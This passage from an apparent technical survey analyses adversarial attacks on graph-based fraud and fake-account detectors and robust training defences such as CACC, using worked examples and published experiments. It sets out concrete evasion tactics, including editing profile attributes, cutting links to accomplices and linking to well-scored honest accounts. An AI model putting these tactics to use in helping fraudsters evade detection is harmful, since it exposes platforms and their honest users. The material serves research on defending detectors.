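Link weights limit how far such changes can spread. A1 has two links of weight 1, so its neighbours can pull it towards "good" by at most 2 points. If its own score is at least 2, A1 stays bad whatever happens to A2 and A3. Hiding all three accounts therefore takes at least one change to A1 and one to A2. A defender could reduce the spread by giving links less weight, but the joint method would then also miss more accounts like A3.

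Attribute changes affect other relational detectors differently. They affect LinLBP only if its priors come from attributes. In a GCN, the same four changes to A1 would bring the average of all three accounts to −1/3 and hide them all. This report discusses attacks on GNNs later, together with changes to links.

### Training against a simulated adversary

A defender who retrains after each attack still lags behind the adversary. The alternative is to choose weights that perform well under the worst changes the adversary could make. Torkamani (2014), in *Adversarial Structured Output Prediction*, traces this idea to Globerson and Roweis, who trained an attribute-only classifier against an adversary that could delete a limited number of attributes. Teo and colleagues extended the approach to any adversary whose best attack can be computed efficiently.

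That condition is hard to meet in collective classification. A graph of 100 nodes with 30 yes-or-no attributes each has 3,000 attribute values. There are about 4.5 million ways to change just two of them, and 2¹⁰⁰ labellings to consider for each. An early attempt, Torkamani and Lowd's *Adversarial Relational Learning with Antagonistic Costs*, had a simulated learner and adversary take turns. On simulated web spam, the method did much better than versions that ignored either the links or the adversary. However, the two sides kept oscillating, with no guarantee that they would settle.

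Torkamani and Lowd's next method, Convex Adversarial Collective Classification (CACC), replaces the alternating moves with a single optimisation problem. It keeps the margin used to train an ordinary associative Markov network (AMN), here written Δ(y, ŷ), the number of nodes that a labelling y gets wrong compared with the true labelling ŷ. But CACC requires that margin even after the adversary has changed up to D attributes:

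min over w ≥ 0 of ½‖w‖² + C · max over x, y of [h(w, x, y) − h(w, x, ŷ) + Δ(y, ŷ)]

Here h is the AMN's score, x is the attributes after the adversary's changes, and the bracket measures how far the true labelling falls short of the required margin. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, and C sets the importance of the shortfall relative to that penalty. When D = 0, the attributes are unchanged and the formula describes ordinary AMN training.

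In the three-account network without an adversary, the largest shortfall is 0. For "all good", for example, the bracket is 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, so the margin is exactly met. After the four changes that hide all three accounts, the bracket is 3 − 2 + 3 = 4. Training against an adversary with D = 4 would adjust the weights to reduce this number.

### The adversary's linear program

Training this way requires solving the inner maximisation, which is the adversary's problem. Torkamani turns it into a linear program, that is, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, which can be solved efficiently.

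The obstacle is that the score contains products of unknowns. The adversary chooses both the attribute xᵢⱼ and the wrong labelling's yᵢᵏ, and the score multiplies them. The linear program replaces each product with a new variable zᵢⱼᵏ that may not exceed either factor. Since the weights are not negative, maximising pushes z up to the smaller of the two, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1. A variable yᵢⱼᵏ replaces the product of two linked nodes' labels in the same way. Finally, all the variables may take fractional values between 0 and 1. The adversary's program is then to maximise

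Σ wⱼᵏ (zᵢⱼᵏ − ŷᵢᵏ xᵢⱼ) + Σ wₑᵏ yᵢⱼᵏ − Σ yᵢᵏ ŷᵢᵏ

subject to

- 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 and Σ (xᵢⱼ + x̂ᵢⱼ − 2xᵢⱼx̂ᵢⱼ) ≤ D
- yᵢᵏ ≥ 0, and the yᵢᵏ of each node add up to 1
- yᵢⱼᵏ ≤ yᵢᵏ and yᵢⱼᵏ ≤ yⱼᵏ for each link
- zᵢⱼᵏ ≤ xᵢⱼ and zᵢⱼᵏ ≤ yᵢᵏ

The first sum is the attribute score of the wrong labelling minus that of the true one. The second is the wrong labelling's reward from links. The third counts the nodes that the wrong labelling gets right, so the adversary gains a point for each mistake. The expression in the budget constraint is 1 if the adversary has changed an attribute from its true value x̂ᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. The program leaves out the number of nodes and the true labelling's link rewards because the adversary cannot affect them.

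### One convex problem

Training still involves a maximum inside a minimum, and the defender's weights multiply the adversary's choices. Duality removes both difficulties. Every linear program that maximises a quantity has a dual, a linear program that minimises another quantity and has the same optimal value.

For example, suppose three possible changes would gain the adversary 3, 2 and 1 points, and D is 2. The adversary makes the first two and gains 5. The dual problem is to choose λ to minimise 2λ plus whatever part of each gain exceeds λ. At λ = 2 this total is 4 + 1 = 5, which is the minimum.

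When Torkamani replaces the adversary's program with its dual, the inner maximum becomes a minimum, and the two minimisations merge into one. The weights also no longer multiply other unknowns. In the example, the gains of 3, 2 and 1 depend on the classifier's weights, and in the dual they are only compared with λ. The result is a convex quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of nodes and links. In the experiments, standard software solved most of these programs in under a minute on a single processor core.

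### Two classes and exact solutions

Allowing fractions could let the simulated adversary do things no real one can, such as remove half a word. Torkamani's main theorem states that this is not a problem when there are two classes and yes-or-no attributes, because the linear program then has an optimal solution containing only zeros and ones.

The proof replaces the limit of D changes with a penalty for each change and treats every attribute value as an extra node. If the word "cheap" counts towards "bad", its node is labelled "bad" when the word is present and "good" when it is absent. The word's weight becomes the weight of the link between that node and the account. Choosing the attributes and the wrong labelling together is then the same as finding the best labelling of a larger AMN.

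With two classes, an AMN always has a best labelling without fractions. If a solution contains fractions, we can lower every fractional "bad" value by the same small amount and raise the matching "good" values, or do the reverse. The total score changes in proportion to the shift, so at least one direction doesn't lower it. We shift in that direction until some value reaches 0 or 1, then repeat until no fractions are left. With three or more classes, fractional solutions can be strictly better.

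This argument works for an adversary who incurs a penalty for each change, but it doesn't fully carry over to a fixed limit on changes. Suppose the limit D is 1, and a malicious account has no links and two words, each with a weight of 1 for "bad". If the adversary removes one word, "bad" still beats "good" by 1 to 0. That meets the required margin, so the worst shortfall from removing whole words is 0. The linear program also allows the adversary to remove half of each word and label the account half "good", which gives a shortfall of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5 per change, the adversary gains exactly as much by removing both words as by removing neither, and an equal mix of the two meets the limit of one change.

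The theorem therefore needs a qualification, but a classifier trained against the fractional adversary still accounts for the real one, because the fractional adversary can do everything the real one can. The classifier's weights may be more conservative than necessary. Fractions also seem to have been rare in practice, since Torkamani reports that the solutions on one dataset with four classes never contained any.

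### Tests on synthetic graphs, blogs and news

Torkamani and Lowd tested CACC on three kinds of data:

- **Synthetic graphs.** Each of ten random graphs had 100 nodes in two equal classes, with 30 yes-or-no attributes per node. A node had eight neighbours on average, seven of them from its own class. Half the nodes had attributes that gave almost no clue to their class, so a classifier could recognise them only by their links.
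- **Political blogs.** The task was to label American blogs as liberal or conservative, using 100 words and the links between blogs. The links came from a collection of 1,490 blogs from the 2004 election, and the words from four crawls in February and May 2012. Training used the text from early May and testing the text from late May.
- **Reuters news.** The articles belonged to four classes (crude oil, grain, trade and foreign exchange) and had 200 words as attributes. Each article had links to the two articles with the most similar text.

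The four classifiers differed in whether they used links and whether their training allowed for an adversary. Those that used only attributes were support vector machines (SVMs), which add up weighted attributes and are trained to separate the classes by a wide margin.

| | Ordinary training | Training against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Attributes only** | SVM | SVM-Invar, from Teo and colleagues |
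| **Attributes and links** | AMN | CACC |

The other three methods are special cases of CACC. Setting D to 0 gives the AMN, setting the link weights to 0 gives SVM-Invar, and doing both gives the SVM. Comparing the four therefore helps separate the effect of D from that of the link weights.

The simulated adversary knew each classifier's weights and attacked each one separately. Its budget ranged from 0 to 25% of the attributes present in the test data, that is, the words that occur. A synthetic graph has about 550 of these, so a 25% budget allows about 137 changes, more than one per node. The defender doesn't know the budget in advance, so Torkamani and Lowd chose the training settings on separate data under attacks of 0%, 10% or 20%.

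CACC had the lowest error at almost every budget above zero. The ordinary AMN did better than SVM-Invar at first, which shows that links helped even against a weak adversary. As the budget grew, the AMN's error rose past SVM-Invar's. On the political blogs it jumped, and in one or two of the eight rounds of cross-validation the AMN did worse than even the plain SVM. By then, so many nodes had the wrong label that the links were spreading errors. The AMN's error rose more smoothly on the synthetic graphs and the Reuters articles. The three-account table has the same crossover, between three and four changes.

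Random changes had little effect on any classifier, even at 25%. Random edits presumably fall mostly on words with little weight, and some help the classifier. A detector that performs well on noisy data may therefore still fail against an adversary who knows which words matter.

When Torkamani and Lowd tuned CACC for a 20% adversary and then tested it without one, its error rose by less than 1% on the synthetic graphs and on Reuters, and fell slightly on the blogs. Blog topics had shifted between the crawls, and a classifier that depends less on any single word may also handle that shift better.

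These results are good evidence that training against an adversary protects an AMN from changes to attributes, but the tests were easier than real fraud in some ways and harder in others. The simulated adversary maximised the margin shortfall rather than the number of errors, because maximising errors is typically intractable. The two goals can favour different attacks. In the three-account network, making four changes to A3 alone gives the same shortfall of 4 as the attack that hides all three accounts, but it hides only A3. An attack that maximised errors might therefore have caused more of them than the tests show. But the simulated adversary could edit any node, whereas a real spammer cannot rewrite honest users' pages. None of the datasets contained actual fraudsters.

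### Robustness as a limit on weights

The ordinary AMN gave a few words very high weights, so changing one of those words could flip a label. CACC kept its weights within a narrower range, which may explain why it works. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, recalls that this observation led him to ask whether a defender could skip the simulated adversary and simply limit the weights.

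A regulariser is a term that penalises large weights during training, such as ½‖w‖² above. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that training an SVM with a regulariser is equivalent to training it against a worst-case disturbance of the data. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extended the result to structured prediction, in which a model predicts many interdependent labels at once, as in collective classification.

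Their proof uses a different model of the adversary. It describes a labelled graph by a list of counts φ(x, y), such as how many accounts labelled "bad" contain the word "cheap", or how many links join two "bad" accounts. The score of a labelling is the weighted sum of these counts, wᵀφ(x, y). Instead of editing individual attributes, the adversary shifts the difference between the counts of the wrong and the true labelling by a list of numbers δ, chosen from some permitted set. The worst shortfall then splits into two parts:

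max over δ, y of [wᵀ(φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ) + δ) + Δ(y, ŷ)] = max over δ of wᵀδ + max over y of [wᵀ(φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ)) + Δ(y, ŷ)]

The split is possible because the same δ are permitted for every labelling. The first part depends only on the weights, so it acts as a regulariser. The second part is the shortfall without an adversary.

The form of the penalty depends on what the adversary may do. Suppose the sizes of all the shifts can add up to at most B. The adversary does best by shifting only the count with the largest weight, which gains B times that weight. With weights of 1.0 and 1.5 and B = 2, the gain is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Protecting against this adversary therefore means penalising the largest weight. If the limit applies instead to the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts), the penalty is B times the Euclidean length of w, which is close to the regulariser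 most people already use. In general, a limit on one norm of δ (a way of measuring its size) leads to a penalty on the dual norm of w. Torkamani and Lowd also cover sets of permitted shifts defined by linear constraints, and combinations of linear constraints and norm limits.

This approach is much simpler than CACC because it only adds a term to the ordinary training objective. It also applies beyond AMNs. The drawback is that the permitted set must cover the effect of every possible edit on every labelling, and it may include shifts that no real edit could produce. The resulting classifier guards against an adversary at least as strong as the real one, and possibly much stronger.

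Torkamani and Lowd tested the regulariser on political blogs again, using one snapshot for each year from 2003 to 2013. They trained on 2004 and tested on every year. The method allows separate penalties for changed words and changed links, but they gave both the same strength. In 2004 the robust and ordinary models were about equally accurate. Both got worse in the years before and after, but the robust model's error was often substantially lower. Torkamani attributes this to the penalty on the largest weight, which stops the model from relying on a few political buzzwords that may go out of fashion. Nobody was trying to fool the classifier, so the test measures how well it handles changing language and provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

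### What the method assumes

CACC handles only yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a page contains a given word. Fraud detectors also use numbers, such as an account's age or a payment's amount, and Torkamani notes that these would require changes to the method. Like any AMN, CACC also relies on homophily, so it would not suit the auction site where fraudsters deal mainly with accomplices.

The defender also has to choose the budget D. Overestimating it did little harm in the experiments, but a single total describes an adversary's options crudely. Torkamani points out that extra linear constraints could restrict the changes to spam pages, or set separate budgets for each page or for its title and body. Lowd, Lessley and De Raj (2014), in *Towards Adversarial Reasoning in Statistical Relational Domains*, propose dropping the fixed budget. Their spammer gains a point for each spam page that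 escapes detection and loses points for every word or link it changes, so it chooses how much to change. The general problem is usually intractable, so they suggest an approximation that requires only that the detector's final labelling score higher than the true one.

Another assumption is that the adversary knows the classifier's weights. Torkamani's survey criticises this as unrealistic, since a spammer facing a search engine has to work out the weights by trial and error. Still, the assumption is a cautious one for training, because a classifier that withstands a fully informed adversary should also withstand a less informed one with the same budget.

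CACC's most serious restriction for a relational detector is its assumption that links stay fixed. This was artificial even in the Reuters test, where the links came from similarities between texts but did not change when the adversary edited the words. The proof for attributes does not extend to links. It can treat a word as an extra node with the label that the word favours, but a link favours agreement between the two nodes it joins rather than either label. Torkamani expected that allowing links to change would almost certainly make the training problem non-convex. *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) took up that problem with an approximation, which a later section describes.

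## What happens when the adversary changes links?

An adversary can hide a malicious account by cutting its links to accomplices or by adding links to honest accounts. Neither change affects a detector that uses only attributes.

### Hiding A3

The joint method labels all three accounts bad by 6 points to 5. The only evidence against A3 is its links to A1 and A2. If the adversary removes both links, only the link between A1 and A2 remains. "All bad" then totals 2 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 4, while "only A3 good" totals 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5, so the method labels A3 good.

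The adversary can also keep those links and connect A3 to H1 and H2, two accounts whose profiles are so clearly honest that the method labels them good in any case. Their "good" scores are 0, so they affect the totals only through their links. Calling A3 bad still gives a total of 6, because its label then differs from those of both new neighbours. Calling A3 good gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7.

| Change to A3's links | A1, A2 and A3 bad | Only A3 good | A3's label |
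|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | bad |
| Cut one | 5 | 5 | bad (tie) |
| Cut both | 4 | 5 | good |
| Add one honest neighbour | 6 | 6 | bad (tie) |
| Add two honest neighbours | 6 | 7 | good |
| Cut one, add one | 5 | 6 | good |

Each change shifts the comparison by one point, so hiding A3 takes two changes, the same number as hiding it by editing its profile. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along links. Among small changes to a target's links, only adding a link to the other class or weakening a link to its own class reduces confidence in the target's true label.

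The adversary can't hide A1 or A2 by cutting links, because their own profiles score 2 for "bad", but it can hide them by adding links. If A1 and A2 each gain two honest neighbours, "all good" totals 3 + 4 = 7 while "all bad" stays at 6, so the classifier labels the whole group "good".

Adding a link is also usually harder than cutting one, since honest users usually have to consent to a new link. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) therefore assigns separate difficulty scores to adding and cutting each kind of link. In the paper's main synthetic network, the easiest way by these scores to cancel the benefit of links was usually to cut all of a fraudster's identity links to accomplices and add a link of another kind for some fraudsters. On average, this took 3.2 cuts and less than one addition per fraudster.

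### Finding the cheapest changes

Wang and Gong express the adversary's task as an optimisation problem. Given a set of target nodes, the adversary wants to

minimise Σ BᵤᵥCᵤᵥ

subject to

- a false negative rate of 1 on the target nodes
- Bᵤᵥ = 0 or 1 for every pair of nodes u and v
- Σᵥ Bᵤᵥ ≤ K for every node u

Bᵤᵥ is 1 if the adversary changes whether u and v are linked, and Cᵤᵥ is the cost of doing so. A change adds a missing link or removes an existing one, so the new adjacency matrix is |A − B|. For example, a change gives |1 − 1| = 0 for A3 and A1, which are linked, and |0 − 1| = 1 for A3 and H1, which are not. The last constraint limits the changes at any one node to K.

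Solving this exactly is impractical. The problem has one yes-or-no variable for every pair of nodes, about 33 million in the smallest network Wang and Gong tested and more than 200 trillion in the largest. The adversary also can't consider the pairs separately, because LinLBP spreads scores through the whole network and one changed link can affect every node. And the false negative rate stays flat until some score crosses zero, then jumps, so it is little help in choosing which small change to try next.

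Wang and Gong therefore solve an approximate version of the problem. They consider only pairs that include a target node. With 100 targets, this leaves about 800,000 pairs in the smallest network. They let Bᵤᵥ take fractional values during the calculation and round them at the end. They also drop the requirement that the false negative rate equal 1, and instead add the targets' scores, multiplied by a constant λ, to the quantity being minimised. The algorithm then alternates between updating the scores and updating the link changes.

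The result may not be the attack with the fewest changes, or the most damaging one within the limit. It also leaves out influencer attacks that change links elsewhere in the network. An adversary with a better algorithm could therefore do more harm than the experiments show.

### What a link is worth

LinLBP adds w times each neighbour's score to a node's prior, so adding a link from the target to node v changes the target's next score by wpᵥ, and removing one changes it by −wpᵥ. The adversary therefore benefits from adding neighbours with negative scores and removing neighbours with positive ones, and benefits more the further those scores are from zero. In Wang and Gong's method, such a change has a net benefit when λw|pᵥ| is greater than its cost Cᵤᵥ.

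In the earlier LinLBP example, w was 0.25 and the final scores of A1, A2 and A3 were 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8. Cutting A3's link to A1 immediately lowers A3's score by 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. Adding a link to a confirmed honest account with a score of −1 lowers it by only 0.25.

Cutting both of A3's links brings its score to 0, which is not negative, so LinLBP doesn't classify A3 as benign. Adding one link to the honest account then lowers the score to about −0.27. If A3 keeps its old links, it needs three new honest neighbours, which bring its score to about −0.13. Either way, hiding A3 takes three changes here instead of two, because this version of LinLBP ignores A3's innocent profile.

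### Tests on four networks

Wang and Gong tested the attack on Facebook friendships, email contacts from the company Enron, trust links between reviewers on the site Epinions, and a Twitter network of 21 million users. The first three contain no labelled fakes, so for each one they copied the entire network, treated the copy as malicious and added 10,000 random links between the original and the copy. The Twitter network has labels for real accounts, with those suspended by Twitter counted as malicious and active ones as honest.

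LinLBP started with 100 nodes labeled malicious and 100 labeled honest on each copied network, and 3,000 of each on Twitter. Before the attack, it detected all 100 target nodes. The adversary could then change up to 20 links at each target.

In the first of three cost models, every change cost 1. In the second, each pair of nodes had a random cost between 1 and 10. In the third, a link between two malicious accounts cost 1, a link to one of 100 honest accounts that the adversary had already compromised cost 10, and a link to any other honest account cost 100.

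The table shows the false negative rate, in percent, for randomly chosen targets. Under the "simple rule", the adversary cuts up to 20 links to malicious neighbours and uses any remaining changes to add links to random honest accounts.

| Network | Average links per node | Random changes | Simple rule | Attack, equal costs | Attack, costly honest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 4 | 39 | 78 | 60 |
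| Twitter | 25 | 2 | 40 | 85 | 82 |
| Epinions | 21 | 3 | 73 | 98 | 92 |
| Enron | 11 | 6 | 67 | 100 | 89 |

The attack did even better on Facebook with other choices of target. With equal costs, it hid 94% of the targets when they formed a connected group and 96% when they were already close to honest users. Members of a connected group have similar surroundings, so hiding one helps hide the others.

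Random changes did almost nothing, just as random edits to words had little effect on AMNs. In the copied networks half of all accounts are malicious, so random new links tend to cancel out. This matters for interpreting theoretical guarantees. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation*, introduce SybilSCAR, a detector whose simplest version uses the same update rule as LinLBP. For a simplified form of another version, they prove that the number of fakes ranked as less suspicious than some honest users is at most of the order of

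g log n / d

where g is the number of links between fake and honest accounts, n is the number of accounts and d is the average number of links per fake within the fake region. The proof assumes that the g links fall at random, so it offers no protection against an adversary who picks its neighbours.

The simple rule is in some ways more worrying than the optimised attack, because it requires no optimisation or knowledge of the detector, yet hid between 31% and 76% of the targets across all the tests. The optimised attack does better by choosing which honest accounts to link to.

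Giving links to honest users a high cost reduced the attack's success, but less than one might expect. The average change in that model had a cost between 9 and 15, so at most about one in seven changes can have involved an honest user whose account the adversary had not compromised. Most of the damage came through the 100 compromised accounts and the adversary's own links. Random costs hardly hindered the attack either. On Facebook with random targets, the average change had a cost of only 1.05, because the adversary had so many possible neighbours that it could nearly always find one with a low cost.

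With equal costs, the attack made between 1,956 and 2,000 of the 2,000 changes it was allowed. The results therefore show how much damage an adversary can do at or near this limit, but give little indication of how few changes would have been enough.

The attack also harmed honest users. LinLBP's false-positive rate rose from 1% to between 9% and 11% on Facebook and from 0 to 10% on Epinions, where 10% is about 7,600 reviewers. The adversary changed at most 2,000 links, so most of these reviewers cannot have gained a malicious neighbour. The attack's effect must have spread to them through other accounts.

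### Why dense networks resist better

The attack succeeded least on Facebook, which Wang and Gong attribute to Facebook having the most links per node. Suppose a target has 44 malicious neighbours, all with the same score. If it adds 20 honest neighbours, their scores must be at least 44 / 20 = 2.2 times as far from zero to outweigh the malicious ones. For a target with 11 malicious neighbours, the honest scores need to be only 0.55 times as far from zero. Cutting links is no better for the first target, because after 20 cuts it still has 24 malicious neighbours and no honest ones. This calculation ignores knock-on effects, but it fits the ranking in the table, where the attack's success with equal costs falls as the number of links per node rises. The table covers only four networks, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

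Detectors that average over neighbours instead of adding them up have a similar weakness. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim show that one new neighbour shifts the average of a node with d neighbours by at most an amount proportional to 1/(d + 1). One more neighbour therefore barely changes the average for a node with 44, but it supplies the entire average for a node with none. In a dataset of Chinese company fraud, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent firms had no neighbours, depending on the type of link, and detectors trained on the clean graph performed far worse under attack.

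A limit of 20 changes is also high for a sparse network. The average Enron account has 11 links, so the adversary could replace all of them and have changes left over. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) question whether such an attack still counts as fooling the classifier. They used synthetic graphs with a known generating process, so they could work out a node's most likely class before and after each change. For most nodes, the usual limits allowed many changes that made a different class the most likely one, so even an ideal classifier would have changed its prediction.

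In fraud detection the true label doesn't depend on the links, since a fake account with 20 honest friends is still fake. But if its links look just like an honest user's, no detector that relies on links alone could distinguish the two. Part of LinLBP's failure on Enron may therefore be due more to a lack of evidence left in the links than to a flaw in the method.

### Attacking with partial knowledge

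Wang and Gong withheld LinLBP's parameters, its training labels and part of the network from the adversary, one at a time, and the attack lost surprisingly little of its effectiveness. The figures here are for Epinions, and the other networks showed similar patterns.

Guessing the wrong θ made almost no difference to the adversary, because doubling θ in the equation doubles every score in the network and changes no signs. The link weight w mattered more, but an adversary that assumed a value 50 times too high still hid 88% of its targets.

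An adversary without the training labels built a substitute set by sampling from its own accounts and everyone else's. Its success rose quickly with sample size and eventually matched that of an adversary with the real labels. Knowing only 20% of the honest accounts and the links among them was nearly as good as knowing the whole network. The attack also remained effective when the adversary lacked all three kinds of knowledge at once. Presumably the adversary only needs to find some honest accounts with strongly negative scores, and rough estimates are enough for that.

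Keeping a detector's settings secret would therefore be weak protection against this attack. However, even the least informed adversary in these tests knew exactly which accounts were malicious and could link to any honest account.

### Does the attack work on other detectors?

Wang and Gong also tested other detectors on the networks they had altered to fool LinLBP. The table shows the false negative rate on Facebook, in percent, for a connected group of targets with equal costs. It includes Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues designed to attack GCNs, with the same number of changes per target.

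| Detector | No attack | Attack designed for LinLBP | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0 | 94 | 22 |
| Joint weight learning and propagation | 0 | 93 | 13 |
| Belief propagation | 1 | 92 | 28 |
| Random walk | 3 | 92 | 33 |
| LINE | 1 | 85 | 58 |
| GCN | 5 | 54 | 64 |

The attack worked almost as well on the other collective classifiers, including one that learns a separate weight for each link. All of them spread scores from labelled nodes, so they usually classify a neighbour as honest if LinLBP does. On Twitter, they missed 80% to 82% of the targets, while LinLBP missed 88%.

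The attack transferred less well to neural methods. LINE learns a list of numbers for each node from its links and trains an ordinary classifier on those numbers. Two similar methods, DeepWalk and node2vec, missed 71% and 69% of the targets. The GCN did best but still missed more than half. Wang and Gong speculate that the GCN picks up more complex patterns in the links.

On Enron, the GCN was a weaker detector even before the attack, when it missed 28% of a connected group. After the attack, it missed 58%. Wang and Gong could not run it on Epinions or Twitter because of memory limits, so the evidence for GCNs comes from the two smallest networks.

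Nettack did better against the GCN and far worse against collective classifiers, and it took nine hours instead of ten seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nettack because it also had to keep the distribution of links per node about the same. Still, it suggests that how well a detector resists an attack designed for another kind of model is weak evidence of how well it would resist one designed for it.

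### How realistic are the tests?

Wang, Jia and colleagues point out that fakes generated by a standard network model lack the communities and clusters of friends found among real people, which could bias the results. Copying a network of real people preserves its structure exactly, but real fakes often have a different structure. In the copied Facebook network, about 90% of the fakes' links go to other fakes, compared with 1.4% in the largest group of fakes on Renren. The copied targets' friends were also often friends with each other, with an average clustering coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.0006 for the fakes on Renren. The copies were therefore easier than real fakes for LinLBP to catch before the attack, but harder to catch for a detector that checks whether an account's friends know each other.

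LinLBP's perfect record before the attack depended on the two halves having few links between them, about 2.5 per fake on Facebook. *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Heeb, Plesner and Wattenhofer, 2024) used the same copied network with 20 such links per fake. SybilSCAR then ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest user only 63% of the time. The figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the adversary aimed one in ten of these links at users known to be honest or at accounts within two steps of them. This adversary did no optimisation. A GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour scored 77% under the same conditions, although nobody had designed the attack to target it.

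Twitter is the most realistic test because its fakes and their links are real. The average fake there already had about 120 links to honest users. But Wang and Gong report no false-positive rate for Twitter, and a detector can catch every fake by flagging nearly everyone. On a larger Twitter network, SybilSCAR ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest user 80% of the time, so catching all the fakes there would probably have required flagging many honest users. The jump from 0 to 85% may therefore overstate how good the detector was before the attack.

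Wang and Gong invented the costs they assign to changing links, and they say that the values 1, 10 and 100 may have no real meaning and serve only to compare scenarios. Assigning a cost of 10 to every link to a compromised account is also odd, because an adversary has to steal an account only once. Better figures were still missing in late 2026. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim found that, in 58 of 90 tests, detectors trained on clean graphs did worse under attack than versions that ignored links, but they too assumed their costs rather than estimating them from operational data.

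The largest omission is that honest users have to accept a link. At the acceptance rate on Renren, gaining 20 honest friends would take about 77 requests per target. The adversary would also have to take whoever accepted, instead of choosing the honest users with the most useful scores. In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of attacks on GNNs in general, arguing that people who run bots control few accounts and cannot see the whole network. An adversary who cannot choose its honest neighbours may do little better than the simple rule. It can avoid part of the problem by leaving existing links alone and adding new fake accounts. Xu, Du and Zeng (2020) reached false negative rates of up to 100% with this approach in *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*.

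The detector was also easy to evade because links were its only evidence against the targets. If its priors were based on attributes, an account with a suspicious profile would be harder to hide, as A1 and A2 were in the joint method.

Wang and Gong did not test any defence either. They suggest training a second classifier to recognise altered links, but warn that an adaptive adversary would try to fool both classifiers at once. Checking whether an account's friends know each other would have revealed little in these tests, since the attack lowered the Facebook targets' clustering coefficient only from 0.54 to 0.49.

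## Can a classifier be trained to expect changed links?

A defender can train an associative Markov network (AMN) to withstand changed links, but only approximately. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace the real adversary with a hypothetical one whose attack is at least as damaging and easier to compute, then choose the weights that perform best against it. In their tests, this robust AMN lost accuracy much more slowly under attack than an ordinary one.

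### Why links are harder than words

The proof behind Convex Adversarial Collective Classification (CACC), the method for changed attributes, turns each word into an extra node with the label that the word favours. The enlarged network is still an AMN.

The same trick fails for the link between A1 and A3, because the label the link favours for A3 depends on A1. It favours "bad" if A1 is bad and "good" if A1 is good. Suppose the link becomes a node that has the label "bad" whenever the link is present. When both accounts are bad, all three labels agree and the reward is correct. When both accounts are good, the link should still add a point, but its label now disagrees with theirs, and an AMN cannot reward disagreement. Giving the link the label "good" causes the same problem when both accounts are bad. As Torkamani points out, the enlarged network is no longer associative, so the proof that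 fractions never help the adversary no longer applies.

The defender's objective stays convex, contrary to Torkamani's expectation. For a given wrong labelling and set of link changes, the shortfall is a linear function of the weights, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. That maximum is hard to compute because the adversary can combine any of 2ⁿ labellings with any permitted set of link changes.

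### The two-level problem

Zhou and Vorobeychik begin with an adversary that can only delete links. For each link, eᵢⱼ is 1 if the adversary keeps it and 0 if the adversary deletes it, and at most D⁻ links may go. The defender then solves

min over w of ½‖w‖² + C · max over y, e of [Σ aᵢᵏ(yᵢᵏ − ŷᵢᵏ) + Σ wₑᵏ(yᵢᵏyⱼᵏ − ŷᵢᵏŷⱼᵏ)eᵢⱼ + Δ(y, ŷ)]

Here aᵢᵏ is node i's attribute score for label k, ŷ is the true labelling and y is a wrong one. The first sum is y's advantage on attributes. The second is its advantage on links, counting only the links that remain, and Δ is the number of nodes y labels incorrectly. The problem has two levels because the defender must choose weights before knowing which links will disappear.

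In the three-account network, with all three accounts malicious, the largest shortfall is 0 when every link is present. It rises to 1 if the adversary cuts one of A3's links and to 2 if it cuts both. With both cut, the labelling "only A3 good" totals 5 and has one mistake, while the true labelling totals 4, so the shortfall is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

Suppose each link has weight v instead of 1 and the attribute scores stay fixed. The shortfall for "only A3 good" is then 2 − 2v with no cuts, 2 − v with one cut and 2 with two. Without an adversary, raising v is an efficient way to catch A3. If the adversary can cut both links, raising v doesn't help catch A3 and only increases the penalty ½‖w‖². Training against a larger budget should therefore produce smaller link weights, unless many nodes have more links than the adversary can cut.

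Allowing the adversary to add links makes the problem much larger. In one test network, 862 documents form about 371,000 pairs, of which only 1,860 are linked. Zhou and Vorobeychik therefore let the adversary add at most D⁺ links, and only between nodes whose true labels differ. Such a link never adds to the true labelling's score, so the only new term is what it adds to the wrong labelling's score. With two classes of equal size, this restriction removes about half of the possible additions.

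They argue that a link between two nodes of the same class gives the classifier useful information, so an adversary would have little reason to add one. Gosch and colleagues prove something similar for one type of random graph, where the quickest way to change an ideal classifier's decision about a node is to add links to the other class or cut links to the node's own class. Each such change is equally effective. In an AMN, however, the two labels can have different link weights. If agreement on "good" is worth 2 points and agreement on "bad" is worth 1, a new link between two malicious accounts adds 1 point to the score of the true labelling and 2 to the score of a labelling that calls both accounts good. The restriction rules out this attack.

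The method also accepts any further linear constraint on the adversary, such as a limit on how much each node's number of links may change.

### From products to a convex program

The inner problem multiplies three unknowns, yᵢᵏ, yⱼᵏ and eᵢⱼ, where CACC had to deal with products of two. Zhou and Vorobeychik replace each product with a new variable zᵢⱼᵏ that may not exceed any of the three. As in CACC, they then allow fractions. The adversary's linear program, without the terms it cannot affect, is to maximise

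Σ (aᵢᵏ − ŷᵢᵏ)yᵢᵏ + Σ wₑᵏzᵢⱼᵏ − Σ wₑᵏŷᵢᵏŷⱼᵏeᵢⱼ

subject to

- yᵢᵏ ≥ 0, and the yᵢᵏ of each node add up to 1
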